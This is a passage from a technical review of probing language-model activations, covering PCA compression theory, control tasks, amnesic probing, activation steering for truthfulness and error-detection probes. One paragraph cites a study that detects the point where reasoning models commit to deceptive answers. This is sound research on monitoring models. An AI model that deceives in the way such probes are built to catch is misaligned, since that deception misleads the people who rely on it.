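- **Leaked signal** arises when the strong direction lies partly inside and partly outside the retained components. The two parts of the data are then correlated, and the regression credits the retained components with some of the effect of the discarded ones.
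- **Variance** comes from noise in the labels, together with the effect of discarded directions that behaves like noise.

The variance part multiplies the noise by

min(k/n, 1) / |k/n − 1|

With 100 labels, this factor is 0.11 for 10 components, 1 for 50, 9 for 90 and 99 for 99. Near k = n, the regression can only just fit the training data, and only with huge weights. Beyond that point, the factor falls again, to 1 at 200 components and 0.03 at 3,584, because many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the regression can use the shortest. Researchers call this second fall double descent. The drawback of using the full width is that, from 100 labels, the regression can recover only about 3 per cent of the signal outside the strong direction.

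PCA also needs enough unlabelled vectors to find the strong direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the first component and the true direction is

c = (1 − g/(s − 1)²) / (1 + g/(s − 1)), where g = d/nᵤ

and c is zero whenever g is at least (s − 1)². Suppose d is 3,584 and the strong direction has five times the variance of the others. With 200 unlabelled vectors, c is 0, so the first component has nothing to do with the strong direction. With 1,000 vectors c is 0.41, and with 100,000 it is 0.99.

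If the label depends mainly on the strong direction, the theory predicts that the best number of components depends on how many unlabelled vectors and labels there are. With few of both, PCA should keep nearly all components, because it can't find the right direction. With many unlabelled vectors and few labels, it should keep very few. With many labels, compression helps little, because the regression can estimate the other weights too. The best number of components is lower when the labels are noisier, or when the strong direction is even stronger or matches the label more closely.

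With unlimited unlabelled data and more labels than entries, the theory says how many labels it takes before dropping the last few components stops helping:

n > d · (1 + 1 / (SNR · (1 − q)))

SNR is the squared length of the true weight vector divided by the variance of the noise, and q is the share of that squared length that lies along the strong direction. For d = 3,584 and q = 0.5, the number of labels needed is about 10,750 when SNR is 1 and 4,300 when SNR is 10. If q is 1, the discarded components contain only noise, and no number of labels is enough.

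The theory also gives a range in which adding an unlabelled example lowers the error more than adding a labelled one. This matters in practice because collecting an unlabelled activation requires only one run of the model.

### Tests of the theory on Pythia

Njaradi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points during training. They used the number of training steps as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled data. For each copy, they projected activations onto the first k components and trained linear probes to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative.

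With 2,000 labels, strong compression gave the best results for models that had trained longer. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising with the number of components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again. The paper attributes this to a weak match between sentiment and the main directions of variation. The theory allows for that, but it would have predicted the opposite if the match were strong, so the result at 100 labels is a weak test of the theory.

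Corrupting the training labels provided a better test of the theory, which predicts that noisier labels favour fewer components. Across nine language tasks and two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, the best number of components fell as label noise increased.

Training steps are an imperfect substitute for unlabelled data. In the theory, more data improves the estimate of fixed directions, but training a language model longer also changes the activations themselves. Njaradi and colleagues report that choosing k always did at least as well as using the full activation. As with the oracle gains from choosing a layer, this result is partly automatic if the same validation data is used both to choose k and to make the comparison.

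### Explained variance is a poor guide

In experiments, explained variance is often a poor guide to how many components a probe needs. Yao and colleagues used probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in tweets and Reddit comments. They reduced the activations of Qwen3-32B (5,120 entries) and Llama-3.3-70B (8,192 entries) to 64 components. With a difference-of-means probe, the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its value on the full activations.

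They assumed that the same would hold for logistic regression and support vector machines, which they trained on the 64 components. But the difference of means is the probe least likely to be harmed by dropping components. Each component's contribution to that probe's score is at most proportional to the component's variance, so late components usually matter little. Logistic regression can give a low-variance component a large weight to compensate, as it would in the two-entry example.

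The components after the 64th could together explain much of the variance, even though the 64th explains well under 1 per cent, because there are thousands of them. If each of the remaining 5,056 in Qwen3-32B explained only 0.01 per cent, together they would explain about half. Yao and colleagues therefore can't infer from the 64th component's small share that the later ones are negligible.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, found a case where the components that held most of the variance left out information that probes could use. They asked models to find the shortest path between two nodes of a small tree, and read the activations at the node labels in their answers. One probe predicted a node's depth in the tree, and another predicted the distance between two nodes. Ten components held about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers, but in a reasoning model with 14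 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and true values rose substantially when the number of components increased from 10 to 50.

The figure of 90 per cent may be high because the tokens were so similar. The main trees had at most seven nodes, so every activation came from one of seven labels in an answer of fixed format. The information about the tree could easily be in the remaining 10 per cent. Dawes and colleagues kept 10 components anyway, because removing the directions found with 50 had a less targeted effect on the model's output. Ten was a reasonable choice for their intervention, but not the best one for prediction.

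*DReSD* (Gritta, Xue and Lampouras, 2025) used activations to speed up text generation. It searches a store of tens of millions of earlier activations for those most like the current one, and proposes the tokens that followed them. The language model then checks several proposed tokens at once. The first 64 principal components held only 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, but adding more components made little difference.

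| Components | Search accuracy (mean reciprocal rank, 100 is perfect) | Acceptance rate of proposed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.5 | 20.1 |
| 64 | 93.6 | 22.5 |
| 96 | 94.2 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 94.2 | 23.0 |

The comparison stops at 128 components, so it doesn't show how well the full activation of 4,096 or 5,120 entries would perform. Still, keeping enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance would have meant storing far longer vectors for little visible benefit.

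PCA did slightly worse than full activations in *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), which predicted the sentence where a reasoning model commits to a deceptive answer. The study tested its classifiers on a kind of situation absent from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Full activation | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.645 | 0.628 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.705 | 0.683 |
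| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.714 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.653 | 0.657 |

Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the signal lies in sparse or extreme directions that PCA weakens. The differences are about the size of the standard errors, though, and they could have another cause. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. If one entry of the activation is informative by itself, PCA spreads it over many components. Even if no information is lost, this makes it harder for the trees to use, though not for a linear probe.

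### Few prompts give few components

After centring, N activations vary in at most N − 1 directions, however many entries they have, just as two points always lie on a line and three in a plane. With 50 prompts, 49 components explain 100 per cent of the variance in the sample, even if the activations are pure noise. Those components may explain much less of the variance for new prompts.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. As a baseline for their own description of the prompts, they averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over the tokens of each prompt and applied PCA. The first 42 components held 64 per cent of the variance, and the first 119 held 95 per cent. Since 150 prompts allow at most 149 components, reaching 95 per cent took most of them. With pure noise in thousands of dimensions, the first 42 components would hold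 roughly a third of the variance, so the activations have some structure, but much less than "95 per cent explained" suggests.

The same limit affects predictions from the components. In this analysis, Li and colleagues fitted both PCA and the regression to all 150 prompts. The regression explained 33.9 per cent of the variation in ratings with the first 42 components, and 39.1 per cent when given 119, of which it used 70. They treat the second figure as a practical upper bound for linear prediction. But in a regression without a penalty, 70 random predictors would explain 70/149, or 47 per cent, of the differences between the prompts' average ratings by chance. Their penalty reduces this effect, but only testing on held-out prompts would reveal how much of the increase is real.

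### Reading components as skills

PCA can also describe a collection of texts that has no labels. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, applied it to 50,000 written solutions to maths problems. They joined the activations of all layers end to end, averaged them over each solution's tokens, centred the resulting vectors and computed their principal components. For Llama 3 8B, each solution is a vector of 131,072 numbers before PCA.

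Kang and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to describe how the solutions with the highest scores on each component differed from those with the lowest. In Llama, the first component separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the first component separated symbolic calculus from proofs about strategies in combinatorial games. The researchers call such contrasts "model-native skills" because they come from the model's activations rather than from a list of school subjects.

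They used the components to choose training data. They ran short trials to find a promising direction along one component, then trained the model on the solutions that scored highest in that direction. With 10,000 examples chosen this way, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.8 per cent on the MATH-500 test, compared with 50.0 per cent when the solutions were chosen at random. Its score was also higher on AMC competition problems (28 per cent compared with 20), but lower on easier school problems (84.5 per cent compared with 86.0).

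These results show that the components can be useful for choosing data, but calling them "skills" is an interpretation. Each component is a direction of variation in one collection of solutions, and several of GPT-5's descriptions concern length or topic, such as short arithmetic answers versus long proofs. Kang and colleagues also tried grouping the solutions by text embeddings from a separate model, and no group was clearly better for training than a random selection. Because this comparison changed both the vectors and the method, applying PCA to the text embeddings would have shown more clearly whether the model's own activations were necessary.

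### Entries and tokens that dominate the components

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take far larger values than the rest. Centring removes such an entry if it is nearly constant, but if it varies, it can dominate the leading components. Suppose 3,583 entries of a Qwen2.5-7B activation have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 60. That one entry accounts for half the total variance, and the first component will be almost identical to it.

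Standardising prevents this by giving each entry the same variance. Gritta and colleagues standardised the activations before PCA and then scaled each shortened vector to length 1. They report that search accuracy dropped sharply without these steps. They say standardising reduces the correlation between entries, but changing an entry's units doesn't change its correlations. Standardising probably helps by stopping a few entries from dominating. However, it also magnifies entries that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

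The massive activation at the first token can cause a similar problem when activations are averaged over tokens. If this vector is 2,000 units long and nearly the same for every text, it adds 40 units to the average for a 50-token text and 20 units for a 100-token text. The first component may then mainly reflect text length. Kang and colleagues start their average at the second token, which avoids this.

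Scale also matters when joining layers. If a late layer's entries have ten times the standard deviation of a middle layer's, the late layer contributes a hundred times as much variance. Kang and colleagues describe centring the joined vectors but not rescaling them, so their components may mostly reflect the layers with the largest activations. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical size before joining them would give every layer a similar influence.

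### Keeping the test data out

The average μ, any standard deviations and the matrix W are part of the probe, so they should come from training data only. If a researcher fits PCA to the training and test prompts together, the components also reflect how the test prompts vary, which the researcher wouldn't know for new prompts. The effect is often small because PCA doesn't use labels, but it can matter when there are few prompts or the test prompts differ from the training prompts. In cross-validation, the researcher has to fit PCA again for each split.

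Dawes and colleagues fitted a separate PCA for each layer on the training responses, and recomputed it whenever the stored version didn't match the current split. Researchers can also add unlabelled prompts from other sources to the data used to fit the PCA, as in the theory of Njaradi and colleagues, as long as these aren't the test prompts.

The components also depend on the texts they are computed from. Yao and colleagues found that matching components of the tweets and the Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity close to zero. A probe trained on the components of one collection gives no weight to any direction outside them, even one that is important in the other collection.

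### Choosing the number of components

Since explained variance is unreliable, the best way to choose k is to compare several values, as well as no PCA, on validation data. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) did this for a detector of malicious prompts that classifies a new activation by its nearest neighbours among stored examples. They tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 components as well as the full activation, and chose separately for text and image inputs.

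| Model | Best choice for text | Best choice for images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64 | No PCA |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 512 | No PCA |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 128 | No PCA |

The best number of components for text differed by a factor of eight between models, so copying 64 from another study is risky. For Gemma with images, using 64 components worked almost as well as using the full activation and cut the detector's own computing time from about a second to less than 50 milliseconds.

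Azov and colleagues had more than 20,000 validation examples. With only 100, which of many values of k scored best would depend a lot on chance, as with the choice of layer. In that case, it is safer to try only a few values and take the smallest k whose score is within one standard error of the best.

### Alternatives to PCA

A ridge penalty, the L2 regularisation that most linear probes already use, does something similar to PCA but more gradually. In a linear regression with penalty λ on uncorrelated components, each component's weight shrinks by the factor

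s_j / (s_j + λ)

where s_j is its variance. PCA multiplies the first k weights by 1 and the rest by 0. In the two-entry example with λ = 1, the ridge factors are 0.99 for the irrelevant entry and 0.5 for the useful one. The useful weight is halved but survives, and the irrelevant weight was close to zero to begin with, so the probe still separates the labels.

The table shows what different methods would typically achieve in this case with 100 labelled examples, if the irrelevant entry follows a bell curve and has a chance correlation of 0.1 with the label. All the methods except ridge reduce the activation to a single number.

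| Method | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.50 |
| First principal component after standardising | 0.92 |
| Random direction | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.56 |
| Difference of means after standardising | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression on both entries | 1.00 |

Ridge also works with very long vectors, as in the all-layer tool-call probes of Sun and colleagues. A fair test of PCA would therefore compare it with a probe on the full activation, with the penalty tuned on the same validation data. Compared with an unpenalised probe, PCA may seem to offer a benefit that any regularisation would bring.

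Random projection multiplies the activation by a matrix of random numbers. It needs no fitting, so nothing can leak from the test data, and it doesn't favour directions of large variance, but it doesn't favour useful directions either. A random 64-dimensional subspace contains on average only 1.8 per cent (64/3,584) of the squared length of any given direction. Suppose two classes are 4 standard deviations apart along one direction and the activations vary equally in all directions. The best probe on the full activation has an AUROC of 0.998. After random projection to 64 dimensions, the classes are about 0.53 standard deviations apart and the AUROC falls to 0.65. The loss is smaller if most of the irrelevant variation lies in a few directions.

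Supervised projection uses the labels to choose the directions. The simplest version keeps the direction that covaries most with the label, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference of means. Its weakness, shown in the table, is that with 100 labels the irrelevant entry's two averages differ by chance about as much as the useful entry's averages really differ. Methods that account for the spread of the data can correct this, but they have to estimate that spread first. Dawes and colleagues used PCA to reduce activations to 10 components, then learned a smaller supervised projection that best reproduced the distances in the tree. Fitting a supervised projection on test data inflates the score much more than fitting PCA there, because the supervised projection uses the labels.

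Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder makes the vector longer. It is a neural network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has entries, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Kang and colleagues use PCA to find a few broad contrasts between whole solutions. They distinguish this from sparse autoencoders, which are used to find narrow features of single tokens, such as being part of a surname. They didn't compare the two methods experimentally.

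A sparse autoencoder might preserve a rare feature that PCA would drop for its small variance, which is the kind of loss Merrill and Srivastava suspect. But training one requires many activations, and because it learns by reconstructing them, it can also neglect features that contribute little to the total variation. A probe on its output has more inputs than one on the original activations and still needs a penalty when labels are scarce.

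## Controls and interventions that test what a probe has found

A good score on held-out examples shows that a probe can predict a label from activations. The model may already represent the property clearly, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels. Even if the model represents the property, it may not use that representation when it generates an answer.

### Random labels as a control

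Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that a representation of grammar can't help with. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe reads a word's activation and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

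selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

The table gives the results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, the recurrent network from the early layer comparisons.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

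The larger network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones. Its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise, so its 97.3 per cent is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual remedy at the time, didn't help. On a harder task, finding a word's syntactic parent, a neural network scored 93.0 per cent on an arbitrary rule and 92.3 on real grammar.

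Researchers still use this control, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). It requires inputs that recur, as words do. In a set of true and false statements about countries, one could give each country a random label rather than each word.

Memorisation is less of a concern when the test facts are new, as in Wu and Wei's truth dataset. The risk is greater for a forecasting probe, because it can learn which topics a model handles badly and then be tested on the same topics.

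### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding structure and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. According to the data-processing inequality, no function f can increase this information:

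I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle also recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less. Therefore

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

This settles whether the activations "contain" a property before anyone trains a probe. An encrypted copy of the sentence contains just as much information, so a perfect probe would tell us about language but not about BERT.

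On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, since it gives the best estimate of the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes memorising its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the control measures the activations as well as the probe.

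Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show where the theory stops applying to real probes. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with multilingual BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. But in six of the eleven languages, fastText did as well as BERT or better. In Turkish, for example, fastText left 0.23 bits and BERT left 0.36. A perfect probe couldn't do better with fastText than with BERT, since BERT's activations also identify the word, but these probes had too few examples to extract all the information.

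In practice, a probe measures how easily it can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is the more useful thing to ask about, and call for a precise definition of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one possible definition, based on the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that has memorised thousands of random tags takes many bits to describe, even if its accuracy is high.

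### What the argument means for comparing layers

If every layer's activations still distinguish all inputs, every layer contains the same information about the label, and a perfect probe would do equally well at any depth. (The embeddings before the first layer are an exception for a probe that reads a single token.) Differences in accuracy across layers therefore reflect how easily a particular probe can read the property. For example, they can show that a linear probe trained on 100,000 labels makes fewer errors at layer 19 than at layer 28, which is all a user of the probe needs to know, but not that layer 19 contains more information about the label.

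Ease of extraction can also differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the property. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent from its second. Its accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent, so individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, that alone could explain the first layer's lead of 0.6 points, even if that layer does not represent parts of speech any better. Running the control task at every layer reveals such cases.

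### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network represents a property only if its task requires it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one training set, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

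A probe for tense, tested on sentences in both tenses, was almost equally accurate whether the model had been trained on past-tense sentences or on a mix of tenses. For a recurrent network that averaged its activations over the words, accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Experiments on whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results.

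Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the same kind of network started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent on the full training data. Even then, accuracy was about the same whether or not the task needed tense. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letter of a string, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether the string contained a "c" that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random.

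These models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. In a language model, almost any property of a text also helps predict some later token, so hardly any property is useless to its training as a whole. But the result still applies to a single answer. For example, the activation after "What is the capital of France?" may encode the question's language and politeness, though neither makes "Paris" more correct.

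### Removing a property

One way to find out whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the activations and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fitted a linear probe with weights w and then removed its direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Subtracting each activation's component along the probe's weight vector w makes the probe's weighted sum zero for all of them. With w = (1, 1), for example, the activation (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the step was repeated until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

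They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted a hidden word correctly. Removing any direction from an activation can make predictions less accurate, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted 57.0 per cent of words correctly in the part-of-speech data and 57.7 per cent in the data for the other properties. All figures except the number of directions are in per cent.

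| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing that property lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. The probe for named entities had an advantage of under 5 points, yet removing that property lowered the model's accuracy by more than 9. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy the most, especially on small grammatical words. Accuracy on words such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell from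 43 to 34. In some sentences, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.09 between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model, in a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to output. The correlation covers only six properties, and the number of directions removed varied widely, so the individual contrasts in the table are better evidence. For syntactic dependencies, the procedure removed nearly all of BERT's dimensions. Removing random directions did just as much damage, so the test could not show whether BERT relied on those dependencies.

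The layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the one the model depends on. When words were masked, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last layer, but probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the model.

The method can remove too much, because each round may delete unrelated features that happen to correlate with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that the repeated projections make random changes to the activations, and that mean projection and LEACE, two newer methods, are more precise. Mean projection removes only the difference between the classes' average activations. For a yes-or-no property, this difference is a single direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 35 directions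 for phrase starts. Removing it is enough because, once the two averages are equal, logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a probe that ignores the activation.

The method can also remove too little. It deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. When BERT could see the words, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. If removal harms the model's performance much more than the random control does, that is good evidence that the model uses something in the removed directions, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't use the property.

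### Shifting activations along a direction

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it, by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes patching as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removal tests whether it is relevant.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to look for truth. Their prompt contained two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how much more probable "TRUE" became. The activations that mattered fell into three groups, at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the group at the end of the statement reached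 up to layer 15, or about 38 per cent depth. A probe may still read truth from the statement's full stop at later layers, but changing the activation there has little effect on the verdict.

Next they shifted this middle group of activations along the directions found by probes. They scaled each shift so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. If D is the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE", the effect of the shift on false statements is

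effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.45. The effect is then 1.05/1.4 = 0.75, where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats false statements just like true ones. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which none of these probes had seen in training.

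| Training data of the probe | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

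The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well whether they were trained by logistic regression or difference of means, but for probes trained on cities alone, the effects of shifting differed by a factor of five or six. The two-entry example from the first section may explain why. False statements centre on (−1, 0) and true ones on (1, 0), and logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). The scaled shift is also (1, −1), so it moves the average false statement to (0, −1). The statement now scores as true on the probe, but it has moved only halfway to the true average along the truth axis, and it has also moved along an unrelated axis. The difference-of-means shift moves it to (1, 0).

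The probe in the last row, trained on likely and unlikely text, is poor at recognising truth in general, yet shifting activations along its direction strongly changed the model's verdicts. For these Spanish statements, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in Llama 2 70B, so the shift may have made the statement seem plausible rather than true. A successful shift shows that the model's output depends on the direction, but not what the direction represents.

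Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make whole answers more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α is the strength of the intervention. A model's score is its share of truthful answers multiplied by its share of informative ones. The intervention raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

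The choice of direction also mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 per cent without a shift, 31.2 with a shift in a random direction, 34.8 with one along the probe's weights and 42.3 with one along the difference of means. The random direction is an important control because it shows that disturbing the model isn't enough to improve its score.

But the gain may partly reflect a more cautious style. When Alpaca had to rank given answers by probability, it put a truthful one first on 31.9 per cent of questions, up only slightly from 27.8. In Vicuna, another LLaMA-based model, truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, while the informative share, calculated from the two scores, fell from about 93 to 84. The same shifts gave LLaMA-7B smaller gains, of 1.5 to 4.7 points, on other question sets. In a comparison that used only 5 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, putting example answers in the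 prompt worked better than shifting activations.

The difference of means doesn't always have an advantage either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several truth probes over 48 combinations of model and dataset, and the difference of means had the weakest causal effect. Researchers therefore have to test each direction in the model they are studying.

### Detection without correction

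In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction that predicts a model's errors can also be used to correct them. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Six had no chat training, and the seventh was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Each model always chose the most likely next token, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer after minor clean-up.

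They read the residual stream before the first token of the answer and at each of the first four tokens. They reduced the activations with PCA, keeping 95% of the variance, and fitted logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. Their baseline was the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities of its output tokens. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

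| Model | Correct answers | Probe before the answer | Probe at its best position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-160M | 10% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 21% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 44% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

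The probe's detection was modest, and confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues also suggest that in larger models the signal is strongest before writing begins, but the evidence for this is weak. The clearest case, Pythia-1.4B, has a p-value of 0.012, which they say survives a Holm correction for seven comparisons. That would require a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

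To try to correct models' wrong answers, researchers computed the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers. They added this difference to the activations at the layer where the probe worked best, at the last position before the answer, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answers became correct for any model at any strength. Shifting the last layer instead, or sampling the tokens at random, made no difference.

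Roy and colleagues conclude that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that the intervention may have been too crude. They shifted activations in one layer at one token position, whereas Li and colleagues changed 48 attention heads at every token.

A third explanation is that the test requires an effect the direction can't produce. The probe's labels record whether the model will answer correctly, which depends heavily on whether it has learned the fact. Suppose the direction represents familiarity with the subject and the model uses it in its response, for example when expressing doubt. Shifting the activations for an obscure subject toward familiarity would then change the tone of the answer, but it wouldn't supply a date the model never learned. Marks and Tegmark tested only whether their intervention switched the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", which requires no new fact.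 A fairer test of Roy and colleagues' direction would measure whether shifting activations along it changes how often the model hedges or declines to answer.

The absence of corrections is also suspicious. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers, and testing six shift strengths on each makes some 14,600 attempts. Even random sampling or a random disturbance should occasionally change a wrong answer to a correct one that was nearly tied with it. A rate of exactly zero could mean that the shift hardly affected the output. Reporting how often the answers changed, and also testing a direction already known to have an effect, would show whether this was the case. The study is therefore good evidence that a direction that detects errors won't necessarily correct them, but weak evidence that the models don't use it.

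### How much of an activation a property accounts for

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of the activation is devoted to a property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the activation from known features of the input, such as the word, its grammatical role or the speaker's identity. Its error is the share of variance it leaves unexplained, UV = 1 − R², with R² defined as in the metamodel study.

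To measure what one group of features contributes, researchers leave it out and fit the regression again. If the unexplained variance (UV) rises from 0.40 to 0.45 without grammar, grammar explains 5 per cent of the total variation beyond what the other features explain. This addresses a problem with ordinary probes, which may predict a word's grammatical role from the word's identity alone.

In BERT, leaving out grammar increased the error, though by less than leaving out the word's meaning and form did. The activations therefore vary with grammar in ways that the word alone doesn't explain.

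The contrast with ordinary probes was sharpest in wav2vec2, a speech model. In its basic version, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer, yet speech sounds accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the speaker did. In a version trained further to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker. Ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds there, although these accounted for a negligible share of the variation.

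Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational and doesn't show what the model uses. The results also depend on which features a researcher includes and how many numbers describe each one. A property that explains little of the variance can still be important. As the section on PCA showed, a direction with 1 per cent of the variance can separate two classes perfectly, and a later layer could read it as well as a probe can. The encoding probe would be useful in studies of truth because it could show whether truth explains any of the activation beyond topic, wording and likelihood.

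### What forecasts and claims about knowledge require

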